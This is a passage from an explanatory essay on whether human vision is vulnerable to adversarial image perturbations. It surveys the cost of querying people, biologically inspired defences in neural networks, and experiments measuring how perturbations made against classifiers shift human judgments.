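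$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}+\frac{0.25}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}.$$

For the shift to be two standard errors, the standard error has to be 0.005, so $n$ is 20,000 for each version, or 40,000 trials in total. At two seconds per trial, that is 22 hours for one direction. A full gradient needs 150,528 directions, which would take about 6 billion trials, or about 380 years of continuous testing.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because most directions would produce a much smaller shift. Suppose the best possible change of 0.01 per value would raise the share of "dog" answers by 40 percentage points. A typical random change of the same size would have an effect 388 times smaller, or about a tenth of a point. The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the square of the shift, so each direction would take nearly 4 million trials, and the full gradient would take about 36,000 years. Larger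 test changes would produce larger shifts, but they might no longer measure the slope near the original picture.

Clear pictures, which matter most to the debate, require even more trials. When someone says "cat" 99% of the time, measuring the same slope in the log-odds takes about 25 times as many trials as at 50%. The person would also get tired, and would remember a picture after seeing it thousands of times.

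Attacks that use only a network's final label avoid measuring the full gradient. Carlini and colleagues say that black-box attacks on networks often need more than 100,000 queries. A person could answer 100,000 questions in about 56 hours, which would be feasible for a paid volunteer. But they report that the models that defeat gradient-free attacks are most often randomised. People's answers also vary, especially near the decision boundary, so an attack that searches there would have to repeat many of its questions.

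### Cheaper searches

An attacker with a good guess about the direction needs far fewer trials. 400 trials, which take about 13 minutes, are enough to detect a 10-point shift in one direction at two standard errors. The main difficulty is therefore choosing which perturbation to test, since it is easy to check whether a particular one has a large effect on people.

An attacker could search fewer directions by testing, say, a hundred broad patterns of light and dark, measuring the slope along each, and combining them. Even with 40,000 trials per pattern, the work could be split among a thousand people and take each a little over two hours. But pooling their answers would reveal only the slopes that people share, so it would miss quirks of individual brains.

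The choice of patterns also matters. If the hundred patterns are unrelated to the true gradient, the slope along their best combination is typically only about 1/39 of the slope along the gradient, so the attacker would have to go about 39 times as far to reach the boundary. This kind of search works well only if people's steepest directions can be built mostly from the chosen patterns.

Surrogate models provide better guesses than random directions do. The cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the person's gradient is the share of the person's slope that the attacker can use. For random directions, the cosine is typically about 1/388. If a surrogate reached 0.1, its direction would be about 39 times as effective as a random one, but still only a tenth as effective as the best. Tested with that surrogate, a person whose boundary was 3 away in the steepest direction would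 appear to withstand changes of up to about 30.

A surrogate can predict the brain's responses to ordinary pictures well and still have the wrong gradients. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, found that, among models that predict neural responses about equally well, only the robustified ones were sensitive to small changes in directions similar to those the brain is sensitive to. Similarly, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that small perturbations strongly affected people's reports of what they saw when computed on robustified networks, but not when computed on ordinary ones.

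When a perturbation from a surrogate fools people, its size sets an upper limit on the distance from that picture to people's decision boundary. A better surrogate can only lower that limit. If the perturbation fails, a smaller one may still exist in a direction that the surrogate missed.

Attackers could also improve the surrogate by repeatedly retraining it on people's answers, as Papernot and colleagues did with the answers of a remote network. This takes far fewer trials than measuring every direction, because the surrogate already contains a lot of information about images. Brain recordings could provide more information per trial than a single choice. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) describes a method for aiming perturbations directly at the activity of primate neurons.

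### What would a complete simulation add?

Nobody has a simulation of a person's brain that could judge photographs as that person does. If someone did, most of the difficulties above would disappear. An attacker could return the simulation to the same state before every trial, so it would never get tired or remember the last picture. If its signals were smooth enough, a single backward pass would give the slope in all 150,528 directions for one draw of noise and eye position, and the attacker could average over many draws. For the network inspired by the eye, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from averaging more than 100 draws.

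Neurons communicate in all-or-nothing pulses, which have no useful derivative, but this probably wouldn't stop the attack. Athalye and colleagues got around a similar problem in artificial networks by running the original computation forwards and using a smooth approximation to compute the gradient.

A simulation would also allow a check that is impossible with a living person. Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking a randomised network first with its random choices fixed, then gradually restoring the randomness. If an attack on the simulated brain worked with fixed noise and a still eye but failed once the noise varied and the eye moved, we would learn that variation between viewings protects people. If it failed even with everything fixed, either the attack would be faulty or the slope would be shallow.

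The simulation of the brain would have to be extremely accurate, because the attacker would be searching for unusual inputs with large effects and might find errors in the simulation instead of weaknesses in the brain. The attacker would then need to test the resulting pictures on the person, which would take only a few hundred trials if the effect were large.

A successful perturbation would prove that the person was vulnerable to it, but a failed search wouldn't prove that none exists. Proving that none exists would require an upper limit on the slope throughout the region the budget allows. Carlini and colleagues say such proofs are often computationally intractable even for networks of modest size.

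## What reasons are there to think that none exist for people?

Even a perfect simulation of the brain would help an attacker only if human vision has adversarial perturbations to find. Wichmann and Geirhos think it very probably has none. By changing each pixel value in a photograph of bananas by at most 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale, they could make ResNet-50, a standard network, classify it as a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile. Their crocodile conjecture is that no perturbation within the same limit would make a person classify the photograph as a crocodile. In an ordinary image file, that limit lets each value change by two steps, as in the experiment Sohl-Dickstein described, where people's choices shifted by only 2 to 3%.

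The test they would accept is a forced choice between "banana" and "crocodile" after at least 100 to 200 milliseconds of direct (foveal) viewing. This helps the attacker a little, because a viewer who sees bananas with an odd sheen can't answer "something else", and the perturbation only has to make "crocodile" seem more likely than "banana".

Wichmann and Geirhos concede that, strictly speaking, nobody knows whether adversarial perturbations exist for people. The usual search methods don't work on people, so we would probably lack examples even if they existed. The conjecture that none exist therefore needs support from what we know about human vision.

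### The argument from shape

Wichmann and Geirhos argue that people rely heavily on shape to recognise objects, and that a tiny perturbation can't change an object's shape or boundaries much.

There is good evidence that people rely on shape. Wichmann and Geirhos describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people saw pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise. People almost always went by the shape, while networks trained on ImageNet went by the texture in 57.1% to 82.8% of cases, depending on their design. In a later comparison of 52 networks, some newer ones, including adversarially trained ones, relied more on shape, but still much less than people did.

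Wichmann and Geirhos also cite a study by Malhotra and colleagues in which people learned to classify unfamiliar objects. The participants relied on shape even though texture was the better clue. This suggests that people can ignore useful patterns, which may include the non-robust features that networks learn.

The claim about boundaries also holds, at least when the limit applies to each pixel value. Suppose the brightness at the edge of a banana jumps from 0.3 to 0.7. An attacker who raises the dark side and lowers the bright side by 0.01 each only reduces the jump from 0.40 to 0.38. Borji shows that a standard edge detector draws nearly the same outlines before and after a small perturbation. An L2 limit gives less protection. Instead of changing every value by 0.01, an attacker could stay within the same L2 limit by changing 20 pixels by 0.5 in all three colours, which is enough to erase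 a short edge completely.

But a viewer can misread a shape even when it survives in the picture. Handwritten digits are almost entirely shape, yet ordinary networks misread attacked digits that people can still read. To support the conjecture, the argument also needs evidence that faint patterns have little influence on people.

The experiment with the cat and the elephant skin is some evidence that none exist for people. If elephant skin at full strength can't outweigh the shape of a cat, crocodile skin at 1% strength is very unlikely to outweigh the shape of a banana. However, an attacker looks for whatever pattern changes the answer most for its size. That pattern need not look like crocodile skin, and it could have a much larger effect than any natural texture. It might work by disturbing the process that extracts shape. Experiments with natural textures don't measure the effect of such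 a pattern.

The argument is also weaker for similar classes. A curled-up cat and a curled-up dog may have similar outlines, unlike a banana and a crocodile, and human and monkey faces share the same basic layout. Suppose that shape favours "banana" over "crocodile" by 10 units of log-odds in one photograph, but favours "cat" over "dog" by only 1 in another. A perturbation that shifts the log-odds by 2 towards the wrong class would reduce "banana" answers from 99.995% to 99.97%, an unnoticeable drop, but would reduce "cat" answers from 73% to 27%. The crocodile conjecture could therefore be true even if tiny perturbations flipped people's answers between similar classes for many pictures.

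### Are people harder to fool than networks?

Like Borji, Wiyatno and colleagues contrast illusions, which people have to craft by hand, with adversarial images, which algorithms generate. But the makers of illusions had no gradient to follow, and fooling a network by adjusting pixels by hand, without seeing its gradients, would probably be very hard too. A fair comparison would give gradients to both the makers of illusions and the people who attack networks, or to neither.

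Borji adds that human vision has gained immense robustness by giving up a negligible amount of accuracy, over "a very tiny sliver of visual space". That may be true, but it matters where the sliver is, because images that cause errors can be very rare and still lie close to almost every photograph, as they do for ordinary networks. Borji also notes that people can't judge the exact intensity of a pixel, because there was no evolutionary pressure to do so. By the same reasoning, there may have been no evolutionary pressure to remove errors that only a computed pattern would trigger.

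### Changes that the visual system can't register

A perturbation can't affect someone's answers if it doesn't change the activity of their visual system. We can turn this into a numerical limit on the size of the effect, for any brain and any perturbation.

Suppose we show someone either the original picture $x$ or the perturbed picture $x+\delta$, each half of the time, and try to tell from their answer which one they saw. If they say "dog", we guess that the picture was perturbed. Otherwise we guess that it was the original. We are right with probability

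$$\tfrac12\,p(\text{dog}\mid x+\delta)+\tfrac12\,\big[1-p(\text{dog}\mid x)\big]=\tfrac12+\tfrac{s}{2},$$

where $s$ is the rise in the probability of "dog".

Now let $A$ be the accuracy of the best possible readout, meaning the best guess that anyone could make from the visual system's entire response on that viewing. The person's answer depends on that response, so the best readout must do at least as well as our simple rule. Therefore $A \ge \tfrac12 + \tfrac{s}{2}$, or

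$$s \le 2A-1.$$

If no readout can distinguish the original picture from the perturbed one more than 55% of the time, the share of "dog" answers can rise by at most 10 percentage points. Someone who called the original a dog 1% of the time would call the perturbed version a dog at most 11% of the time. For that share to rise from 1% to above 50%, some readout would have to distinguish the two pictures at least 74.5% of the time.

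In the extreme case, the monitor doesn't display the perturbation, so it never reaches the viewer. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) points out that many perturbations like the one in the panda picture are too small to change any pixel value on the screen. The perturbation then cannot shift the viewer's responses, and even the best readout of the viewer's brain could only guess which image was shown, and would be right half of the time.

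This limit does not apply to every change that people fail to notice. Suppose that someone asked whether pictures have been altered is right only 55% of the time, but that the alteration raises their "dog" answers from 5% to 65%. An experimenter who looked at the "dog" answers could tell the two pictures apart 80% of the time. The person's visual system registered the change, but the person didn't know that seeing a dog was the clue. A poor score for noticing changes therefore shows only that one readout is poor, and a better one may exist.

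If the eye or the brain protects people from a perturbation, it must either lose the change to the image or register it with little effect on the person's answer. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms that might do this, and they have built some of them into artificial neural networks and attacked those networks.

### Blur and noise

The eye's optics remove the finest detail before any receptor responds. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (Reddy, Pant and colleagues, 2020) puts the optical cutoff at around 60 cycles per degree of visual angle, where a cycle is one light and one dark stripe. At the centre of gaze, the cones, the receptors for daylight vision, are about 27 arcseconds (3600ths of a degree) apart, which is about the spacing needed to capture whatever the optics let through.

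A pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next has one cycle for every two pixels, so the optics remove it only if the picture has at least 120 pixels per degree. A picture 224 pixels wide would have to be less than 2 degrees across, about the width of a thumb at arm's length. The pictures that Elsayed and colleagues used extended to 14.2 degrees. At that width, the finest pattern in a 224-pixel picture would have only about 8 cycles per degree, far below the cutoff of 60. An attacker who knows about the blur can also use coarser patterns. When Reddy and colleagues added blur to a network, the network became only slightly more robust.

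Noise may matter more, because it affects coarse patterns as well. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) replaced the first stage of several networks with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to process most signals from the eyes. The model consists of filters that respond to stripes of various widths and orientations, and it adds random noise to every response. As in real neurons, the variance of the noise equals the average response.

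They compared one of these networks with an ordinary one and with two others that had special training. All of them classified photographs from ImageNet:

| Network | Unaltered pictures | Ordinary corruptions (noise, blur, weather) | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6% | 38.8% | 16.4% |
| Adversarially trained | 62.4% | 32.3% | 52.3% |
| Trained on noisy and restyled pictures | 74.1% | 52.6% | 17.3% |
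| With the model of V1 | 71.7% | 40.0% | 51.1% |

The model of V1 gave almost as much protection as adversarial training, and the network lost less accuracy on ordinary pictures. Without the model's noise, accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 percentage points. The noise did more than hide the gradient. The researchers averaged 10 noisy gradients at each step of the attack, and a network trained with noise kept more than half of its added robustness when they switched the noise off for the attack. They conclude that the noise helped mostly by making the later layers learn more robust representations.

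The table also weakens the common argument that people are safe because they cope well with random noise. Wichmann and Geirhos report that people still answered 50 to 60% of trials correctly, with 16 answers to choose from, at a noise level where the networks in the same test did no better than chance. But in the table, the network trained on noisy and restyled pictures handled ordinary corruptions best and was still almost as easy to attack as the ordinary network, while the adversarially trained network withstood the attack best despite handling corruptions worst.

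However, the attack in the table was weak. The scores are averages over six small budgets in three norms, and the L-infinity budgets were 1/1020 and 1/255, which are a quarter of a step and one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Dapello and colleagues found that accuracy fell to zero as the budget grew. In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe (2023) retested the V1 model with a small network on CIFAR-10, using the standard budget of 8/255. The V1 model got 9.47% of the pictures right, slightly worse than guessing, while an adversarially trained network got 31.49%. The limit in the crocodile conjecture is about two and a half times the largest L-infinity budget in the table and about a third of the one Su and Kempe used.

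Su and Kempe also replaced the model of V1 with a general-purpose transform, which breaks a picture into patterns of different sizes, and added random noise. Under the same attack, the new network classified up to 24.84% of pictures correctly, although the version that did so reached only 46.12% on unaltered pictures. So the noise seems to help the network resist the attack, but the details copied from monkey brains may not explain the resistance.

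The protection that neural noise gives a viewer also depends on how long they look. Dapello and colleagues matched the noise in their network to 25 milliseconds of neural activity, during which a neuron fires 0.324 times on average. If the variance equals the mean, the mean is √0.324, or 0.57, times the standard deviation. Over 200 milliseconds at the same rate, a neuron would fire about 2.6 times, and the ratio would be 1.6. Noise should therefore protect a viewer less at the viewing times that Wichmann and Geirhos specify than it protected the network.

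### Uneven sampling and several fixations

The retina samples a scene densely where the eye is pointing and more sparsely further out. Reddy and colleagues imitated this by resampling each picture around a chosen point. Their network processed five such versions, one centred on the middle of the picture and four on points towards the corners, and averaged the scores. A second network received crops of several sizes around each point, all shrunk to the same number of pixels, to imitate how V1 processes a scene at several scales.

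Both networks were about 0 to 30 percentage points more accurate than the best comparison network for budgets up to 0.02, which includes the 0.01 in the crocodile conjecture, depending on the pictures and the attack. On ImageNet, the network with uneven sampling was also slightly more accurate on unaltered pictures, at 62.90% against 61.28%. But neither network gained much under larger budgets. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy was close to zero at 0.05, and an adversarially trained network did better than both.

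One of the comparison networks also averaged its scores over five regions of the picture but sampled each region evenly. Reddy and colleagues found that averaging alone didn't make it more robust. They suspect that uneven sampling leads a network to learn larger features, which are harder to disturb.

It is unclear how much of this would help in the test that Wichmann and Geirhos propose. They describe 200 milliseconds as a single fixation, so a viewer might not have time to look again. A small picture at the centre of gaze would also fall where sampling is densest. If people withstand perturbations under those conditions, something else must be protecting them.

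Reddy and colleagues checked for gradient masking and found no sign of it. Their attacks brought accuracy to zero when the budget was large enough, and a network's own gradients worked much better than those of a surrogate. Most of their attacks took only five steps, though, and stronger ones might have found more errors. (Raising the number to 20 hardly changed the gains.)

They consider two interpretations of such failures. If no addition makes networks of this general type as robust as people, such networks may be the wrong model of primate vision. But if increasingly accurate models of primate vision remain vulnerable, people may be vulnerable too. The models are still too crude to support one interpretation over the other.

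### Electrical connections in the retina

*Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains from an even simpler mechanism, the gap junction, which is an electrical connection between neighbouring cells. In the model, each receptor handles one pixel, and current flows between neighbours in proportion to the difference in their voltages. This smooths out isolated changes before the picture reaches the network.

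The researchers put this filter in front of three ordinary networks and tested them on greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 pictures. Under a 30-step attack with a budget of 0.03, accuracy was between 43.6% and 68.4%. When they added training on pictures with random black and white specks, accuracy rose to between 69.1% and 85.0%. The top figure is not far below the roughly 89% that an ordinary network scored without any attack.

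Two of the three networks trained with specks did better under this attack than under a one-step attack with half the budget. One scored 83.1% under the stronger attack and 75.7% under the weaker one. When a stronger attack does less damage, it is probably badly aimed. This one was badly aimed because Yue and colleagues had computed the perturbations without the filter and applied the filter afterwards. When they rewrote the filter so that gradients could pass through it, both attacks succeeded.

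They acknowledge that the filter probably masks the true gradient, but still think it could protect people, because the cortex sends no feedback to the retina. That doesn't follow, because anyone with an accurate model of the retina could compute its gradient without that feedback. The missing feedback may limit how much the brain can train the retina, but it doesn't make people's judgments less sensitive to changes in a picture.

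### Feedback within the brain

Signals also travel from later visual areas back to earlier ones. Borji suggests that this feedback may be the most important thing missing from current networks. It might let the brain check its first guess against the picture. For example, if a faint pattern made a banana look briefly like a crocodile, the brain could use the banana's outline to correct the mistake.

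If feedback protects people, they should be easier to fool when it has no time to act. Experimenters can reduce its influence by showing a picture briefly and then replacing it with noise, as in the experiment with the elephant skin. People still went by shape in that experiment, so their preference for shape doesn't seem to need much feedback. But the experiment didn't include adversarial perturbations, so feedback could still help protect people against those.

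Wichmann and Geirhos doubt that feedback gives a system abilities it couldn't have otherwise. Any network with feedback loops that runs for a limited time computes the same function as a longer network without loops, in which each pass through a loop becomes a new layer. Loops alone don't guarantee robustness either. CORnet-S, one of the ordinary networks that Dapello and colleagues attacked, has such loops, and its accuracy still fell nearly to chance under the larger of their two sets of limits on perturbation size. An attacker with white-box access could also follow the gradient back through every pass, as engineers already do when they train networks with loops.

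## Do perturbations made against ordinary networks affect human judgments?

Researchers can use models of vision to hypothesize what might protect people from adversarial perturbations, but they have to test people to find out whether a perturbation changes human answers. Several groups have done this with perturbations made against ordinary networks.

### Brief glimpses

Elsayed and colleagues designed their experiment to make transfer likely. A perturbation that fools several networks is more likely to fool another one, so they computed each perturbation on ten networks at once. For the main comparison, they kept a picture only if it fooled all ten.

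The researchers also put a simple model of the retina before the networks that blurred each picture more strongly towards its edges. They set the amount of blur from measurements of macaque vision and the viewer's distance from the screen. Because gradients can pass through the blur, they could avoid using the perturbation budget on details that a viewer couldn't see.

The 38 participants saw each photograph for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten frames of high-contrast noise followed, to limit further processing. Participants then pressed one of two buttons to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Each person completed between 140 and 950 trials. Some photographs were unaltered, some carried an adversarial perturbation towards the other class, and some carried the same perturbation upside down. The perturbations could change each pixel value by at most 32 on the 0-to-255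 scale.

The adversarial perturbations caused more errors than the upside-down ones. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, give a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference. If we count each person's score on each pair of classes separately, accuracy was lower with the adversarial perturbation than with the upside-down one in 61 of 91 cases. (The cases aren't fully independent, because most people contributed more than one.)

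The same pictures had a far larger effect on two networks that Elsayed and colleagues had not included in the ten. Those networks classified 85% to 95% of the pictures correctly when the perturbation was upside down, but only 6% to 17% when it was the right way up.

The upside-down perturbation controls well for the amount of noise, but not for its location. An adversarial perturbation might blur the outline of a cat's ear, while the upside-down version puts the same marks on the carpet. People could make more errors on the adversarial image because the perturbation hid a useful feature, even if it didn't make the cat look like a dog.

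Another set of trials deals with this problem better. Participants saw a picture that belonged to neither class, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". Hiding parts of an aeroplane gives no obvious reason to prefer either answer, yet people chose the targeted class more than half of the time for all three pairs of classes. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for broccoli and cabbage. The effect was statistically significant only when people answered quickly. The perturbation budget in these trials was slightly larger, at 40.

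Elsayed and colleagues suggest two reasons why most of their pictures did not fool people who had unlimited time. Feedback within the brain may make people more robust. Or people may still be vulnerable, but to perturbations that networks without feedback don't help us find.

Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat-and-dog task online with about 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the adversarial perturbation and 8.9% with the control. People made far fewer errors than after a brief glimpse, but the 4.6-point gap between the two conditions is within the range measured for brief glimpses. The researchers accept that some of the original effect may have come from perturbations that hid important parts of the picture, a problem that more viewing time would not necessarily solve.

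### Is a hurried glimpse a fair test?

Wichmann and Geirhos argue that these results don't prove that people have adversarial examples. They point out that people chose correctly only about 75% of the time to begin with, when guessing would have given 50%. The classes in each pair were similar, and the perturbations were of medium size. The pictures were also 14.2 degrees wide, so they extended well beyond the central 2 degrees or so where people see most sharply.

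The size of the drop in accuracy depends heavily on the low starting accuracy. Suppose a perturbation reduces accuracy from 75% to 68.5%, a drop in the middle of the measured range. This is a shift of about 0.3 in log-odds. If the same shift applied to a picture that people classify correctly 99% of the time, their accuracy would fall only to about 98.6%, which is too small a drop to count as fooling people.

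The perturbation budget and the exposure time also fall outside the limits that Wichmann and Geirhos set for a convincing case. The width of the pictures is a smaller problem for the comparison with networks, because the model of the retina accounted for the loss of detail away from the centre of gaze.

These objections limit what we can conclude from the experiment, but they don't account for the result. Wichmann and Geirhos themselves call the design sensible for studying small effects under extreme conditions, and accept that perturbations of this size are more than arbitrary noise to people. The trials with no correct answer support this, since random noise would not favour the class the attacker chose.

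### Two versions of the same picture

Veerabadran and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier experiment, then removed the time limit and reduced the maximum size of the perturbations. Sohl-Dickstein, a member of both groups, described this work in his talk. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, which stayed on the screen until they answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Since both versions came from the same photograph, its original content gave no reason to prefer either one.

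They ran three experiments of this kind online, each with four groups of about 100 people. The perturbations came from six networks, and the budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. Participants used their own screens at home, so the researchers computed perturbations that would still work if the picture was rotated, shifted or resized. Each person answered 104 questions, including eight with an obvious answer, which were used to exclude people who weren't paying attention.

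In each experiment, participants chose the version that the networks favoured slightly more than half of the time:

| The two versions | Participants | Choices that matched the networks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A picture of the named class, perturbed to be more or less like that class | 389 | 53–55% |
| A picture of something else, perturbed towards the named class, or with the same perturbation mirrored | 396 | 55–57% |
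| A picture of something else, perturbed towards the named class or towards a third class | 389 | 55–57% |

The effect grew with the budget in all three experiments and was statistically reliable in each, even at the smallest budget, 2. In the third experiment, people at that budget chose the predicted picture 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time.

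An effect this small can't be seen in one person's answers. If the questions were spread evenly over the four budgets, each participant answered 24 at the smallest one. At 52%, a participant would make about 12.5 predicted choices on average, instead of the 12 expected by chance. But together the 389 participants would have given more than 9,000 answers at that budget. With that many, chance alone would typically move the overall percentage by only about half a point, so a two-point difference is hard to attribute to luck.

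Each experiment has a weakness that another one addresses. In the first, a perturbation might make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. The second avoids this by using the same perturbation in both pictures, mirrored in one of them. But the unmirrored version looked more distorted, so people might have picked whichever picture seemed odder. The researchers tested this separately and found that perceived distortion did not explain the choices.

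The third experiment provides the best evidence that the target class matters. The paired target classes were sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, and elephant and clock. For example, some participants might see two versions of a picture of an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They chose which looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and which looked more like a truck in others. Their preferences changed with the question, so they weren't just choosing the sharper or stranger picture. This also partly answers the objection about similar classes, because people don't normally confuse cats with trucks.

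The researchers found no sign that a few unusual pictures produced the effect, or that it depended on how noticeable the perturbation was. People and networks share an overall tendency, but the networks were poor at predicting *which* pictures would affect people most. Across pictures, the rank correlation between people's bias and an independent network's was between 0.13 and 0.29.

The researchers asked participants to use their own perceptual judgment, but also told them that they would compare the answers with a machine's on the same task. Some participants may have tried to guess what the machine would choose, though this seems unlikely to explain the whole effect, especially at a budget of 2, where they had little to guess from.

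### Which networks transfer best?

Veerabadran and colleagues also compared two types of network that had been trained on the same data and were about equally accurate. Convolutional networks apply small filters across the picture and combine their responses in later layers, somewhat like the early visual system. Self-attention networks divide the picture into patches and can combine information from any of them at once.

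When different participants saw perturbations from each type of network, they made the predicted choice 51.5% of the time for convolutional networks and 52.5% for self-attention networks, a difference that wasn't statistically reliable. In a more sensitive test, participants saw two versions of the same photograph, one perturbed by each type of network towards the same class with a budget of 16, and chose the version that looked more like that class. They chose the self-attention version more often, with a 95% interval of 10 to 13 percentage points for the difference.

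The self-attention networks also relied slightly more on shape, classifying pictures like the cat with elephant skin by shape 46.9% of the time, compared with 41.7% for the convolutional networks. Perturbations made against the self-attention networks contained more marks along edges, and people tended to prefer the picture whose perturbation had stronger edges. That correlation was only 0.16, though, so edges alone explain little of the preference.

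The researchers conclude that people and networks respond to some of the same statistical patterns in natural images, and that this doesn't require a network's design to closely resemble the brain. The comparison supports the second point quite well, since the design less like the visual system worked at least as well. It also gives little support to the idea that transfer requires a model of the eye. Elsayed and colleagues had suspected that the retinal blur was important after inspecting a few pictures made with and without it, but in the later study, adding the blur did not clearly increase the effect on people.

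### Why a preference is not a misclassification

Someone who says that one picture of an omelette looks more like a cat than another doesn't think that either shows a cat. The question forces a choice, and a very small difference can decide the answer when the two pictures are otherwise the same.

Suppose a person would call the original picture a cat instead of an omelette once in 10,000 viewings. A preference of 52% corresponds to a difference of 0.08 in log-odds. If a perturbation shifted the person's ordinary judgment by the same amount, they would call the picture a cat about 1.08 times in 10,000. The forced comparison would reveal the shift, but the person would still almost always see an omelette.

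By the same calculation, someone who says "cat" 99% of the time when choosing between "cat" and "dog" needs a shift of about 4.6 to reach the decision boundary, nearly 60 times as large as 0.08. The comparison is only approximate, because people may weigh evidence differently when they compare two pictures than when they name one. The true shift may also be larger than 0.08, because inattentive answers pull the preference towards 50%. A perturbation computed from the person's own gradients might have a much larger effect.

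Veerabadran and colleagues also asked participants to classify altered pictures one at a time. Participants made relatively few errors, even at a budget of 16. The experiments therefore found a reliable influence on human judgment, but few pictures that people misclassify.

A small influence could still matter if someone applied it to pictures seen by millions of people. Both groups suggest that an attacker might be able to make a politician look more or less trustworthy in a photograph. Neither tested this, as their experiments concern what an object looks like. It is unclear whether perturbations made against object classifiers could have a useful effect on trust.

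### Guessing what a machine said

Researchers have also tested whether people can tell how a network classified an adversarial image. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess those answers. Seven of their eight experiments had about 200 participants each, and the other had 400.

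Most of the experiments used "fooling images", which are meaningless patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. One is a round golden blob that AlexNet classified as a bagel. The other experiments used altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with strange surface textures.

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of participants who matched the machine more often than chance. This was between 81% and 98%, which suggests that people and machines largely agree. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, recalculated the results as the average share of pictures on which a person and the machine gave the same answer:

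| Task | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns: the machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns: the machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns: guess the machine's label from 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns: "What is this?", with the same 48 labels | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static-like patterns: match one of eight to a label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: guess which other digit the machine saw | 16.0% | 11.1% |
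| Photographs with a patch of noise: two labels | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with altered textures: two labels | 59.6% | 50% |

The two ways of counting give very different impressions. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person who guesses at random will match the machine once on average. Anyone who matched it twice therefore counted as agreeing with it, even after disagreeing on the other 46 pictures. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that this method would count about 45% of blindfolded participants as agreeing. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on half of the pictures.

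Agreement was still above chance overall, although it was no better than chance for 21 of the 48 patterns. A few patterns looked like the object, such as one that plainly showed a chain-link fence. Others had a colour or shape that fitted several labels. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using simple clues to rule out bad answers, and ran five experiments to test how much agreement depended on the choice of pictures and labels.

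In the first experiment, 200 people saw ten of the original patterns, each with four possible labels. For half of the participants, the three wrong labels were random. For the other half, all four labels fitted some obvious feature of the pattern. For example, a bright orange curve that the network labelled "volcano" came with the alternatives "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Participants chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random, but only 28.5% of the time when they were competing labels. Guessing would give 25%.

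The second experiment used the same classes with different patterns, which other participants had chosen as looking most or least like each class. A network was equally confident about both kinds, but people agreed with it well above chance on the most similar patterns and below chance on the least similar. In the third experiment, people chose among ten labels. They matched the network about 26% of the time on patterns made against networks trained on photographs, but only at or slightly above the chance rate of 10% when the networks were trained on digits.

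For the fourth, the researchers generated new static-like patterns against AlexNet and another network, ResNet-18. Participants saw three at a time and tried to find the one that matched a named class. They performed at chance overall and did not do reliably better on any single pattern.

The fifth experiment tested patterns that nearly all of ten networks classified the same way. People again did well with random labels and fell below chance with competing ones, although these patterns should have produced more agreement if transfer between networks predicted transfer to people. Two networks chosen at random agreed on a pattern more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time.

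The competing labels made the test demanding, because the researchers picked them to fit the patterns. Still, the networks gave their own labels high confidence and ranked them above all 999 alternatives, including the ones that tempted people. The experiments show that people can often see something that fits the machine's label, but it is usually too vague to lead them to that label without help.

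### Predicting an error without sharing it

Even if people in the guessing task matched the network's answer every time, that would not show that the images fool them. Teachers can predict that a pupil will misread a word without misreading it themselves. Wichmann and Geirhos likewise distinguish anticipating a network's answer from being vulnerable to the perturbation that caused it.

In the experiment with digits, a person looks at an altered 4 and sees a 4. They must then guess which digit other than 4 the machine classified it as. If they notice a stray mark and guess 9, they may be right about the machine, but they still see a 4, so the perturbation has failed by the standard that compares a viewer's answers before and after the alteration.

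When Zhou and Firestone asked "What is this?" instead, agreement hardly changed. This comes closer to testing what people see, but the patterns had no original image that people had classified correctly, and participants had to choose one of the 48 labels. Zhou and Firestone note that a cloud can look like a dog without seeming to *be* one. People can ordinarily express that difference, but neither the participants nor the networks could do so by choosing a label.

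People can also share a machine's error without being able to predict it. Someone can mistake a spider for a snake after a brief glimpse without any idea of how a network would classify the picture. The small effects in the experiments with brief glimpses and paired pictures are therefore more relevant to human vulnerability than the larger effects in the guessing task.

Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could see a gibbon in the panda picture, even if they had to choose between two labels. The later results with paired pictures suggest a small qualification, because perturbations with a budget of 2, close to the one used for the panda, slightly affected which version people preferred. But those participants could compare two versions side by side, which is much easier than labeling a single picture.

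### Brain activity without a change in judgment

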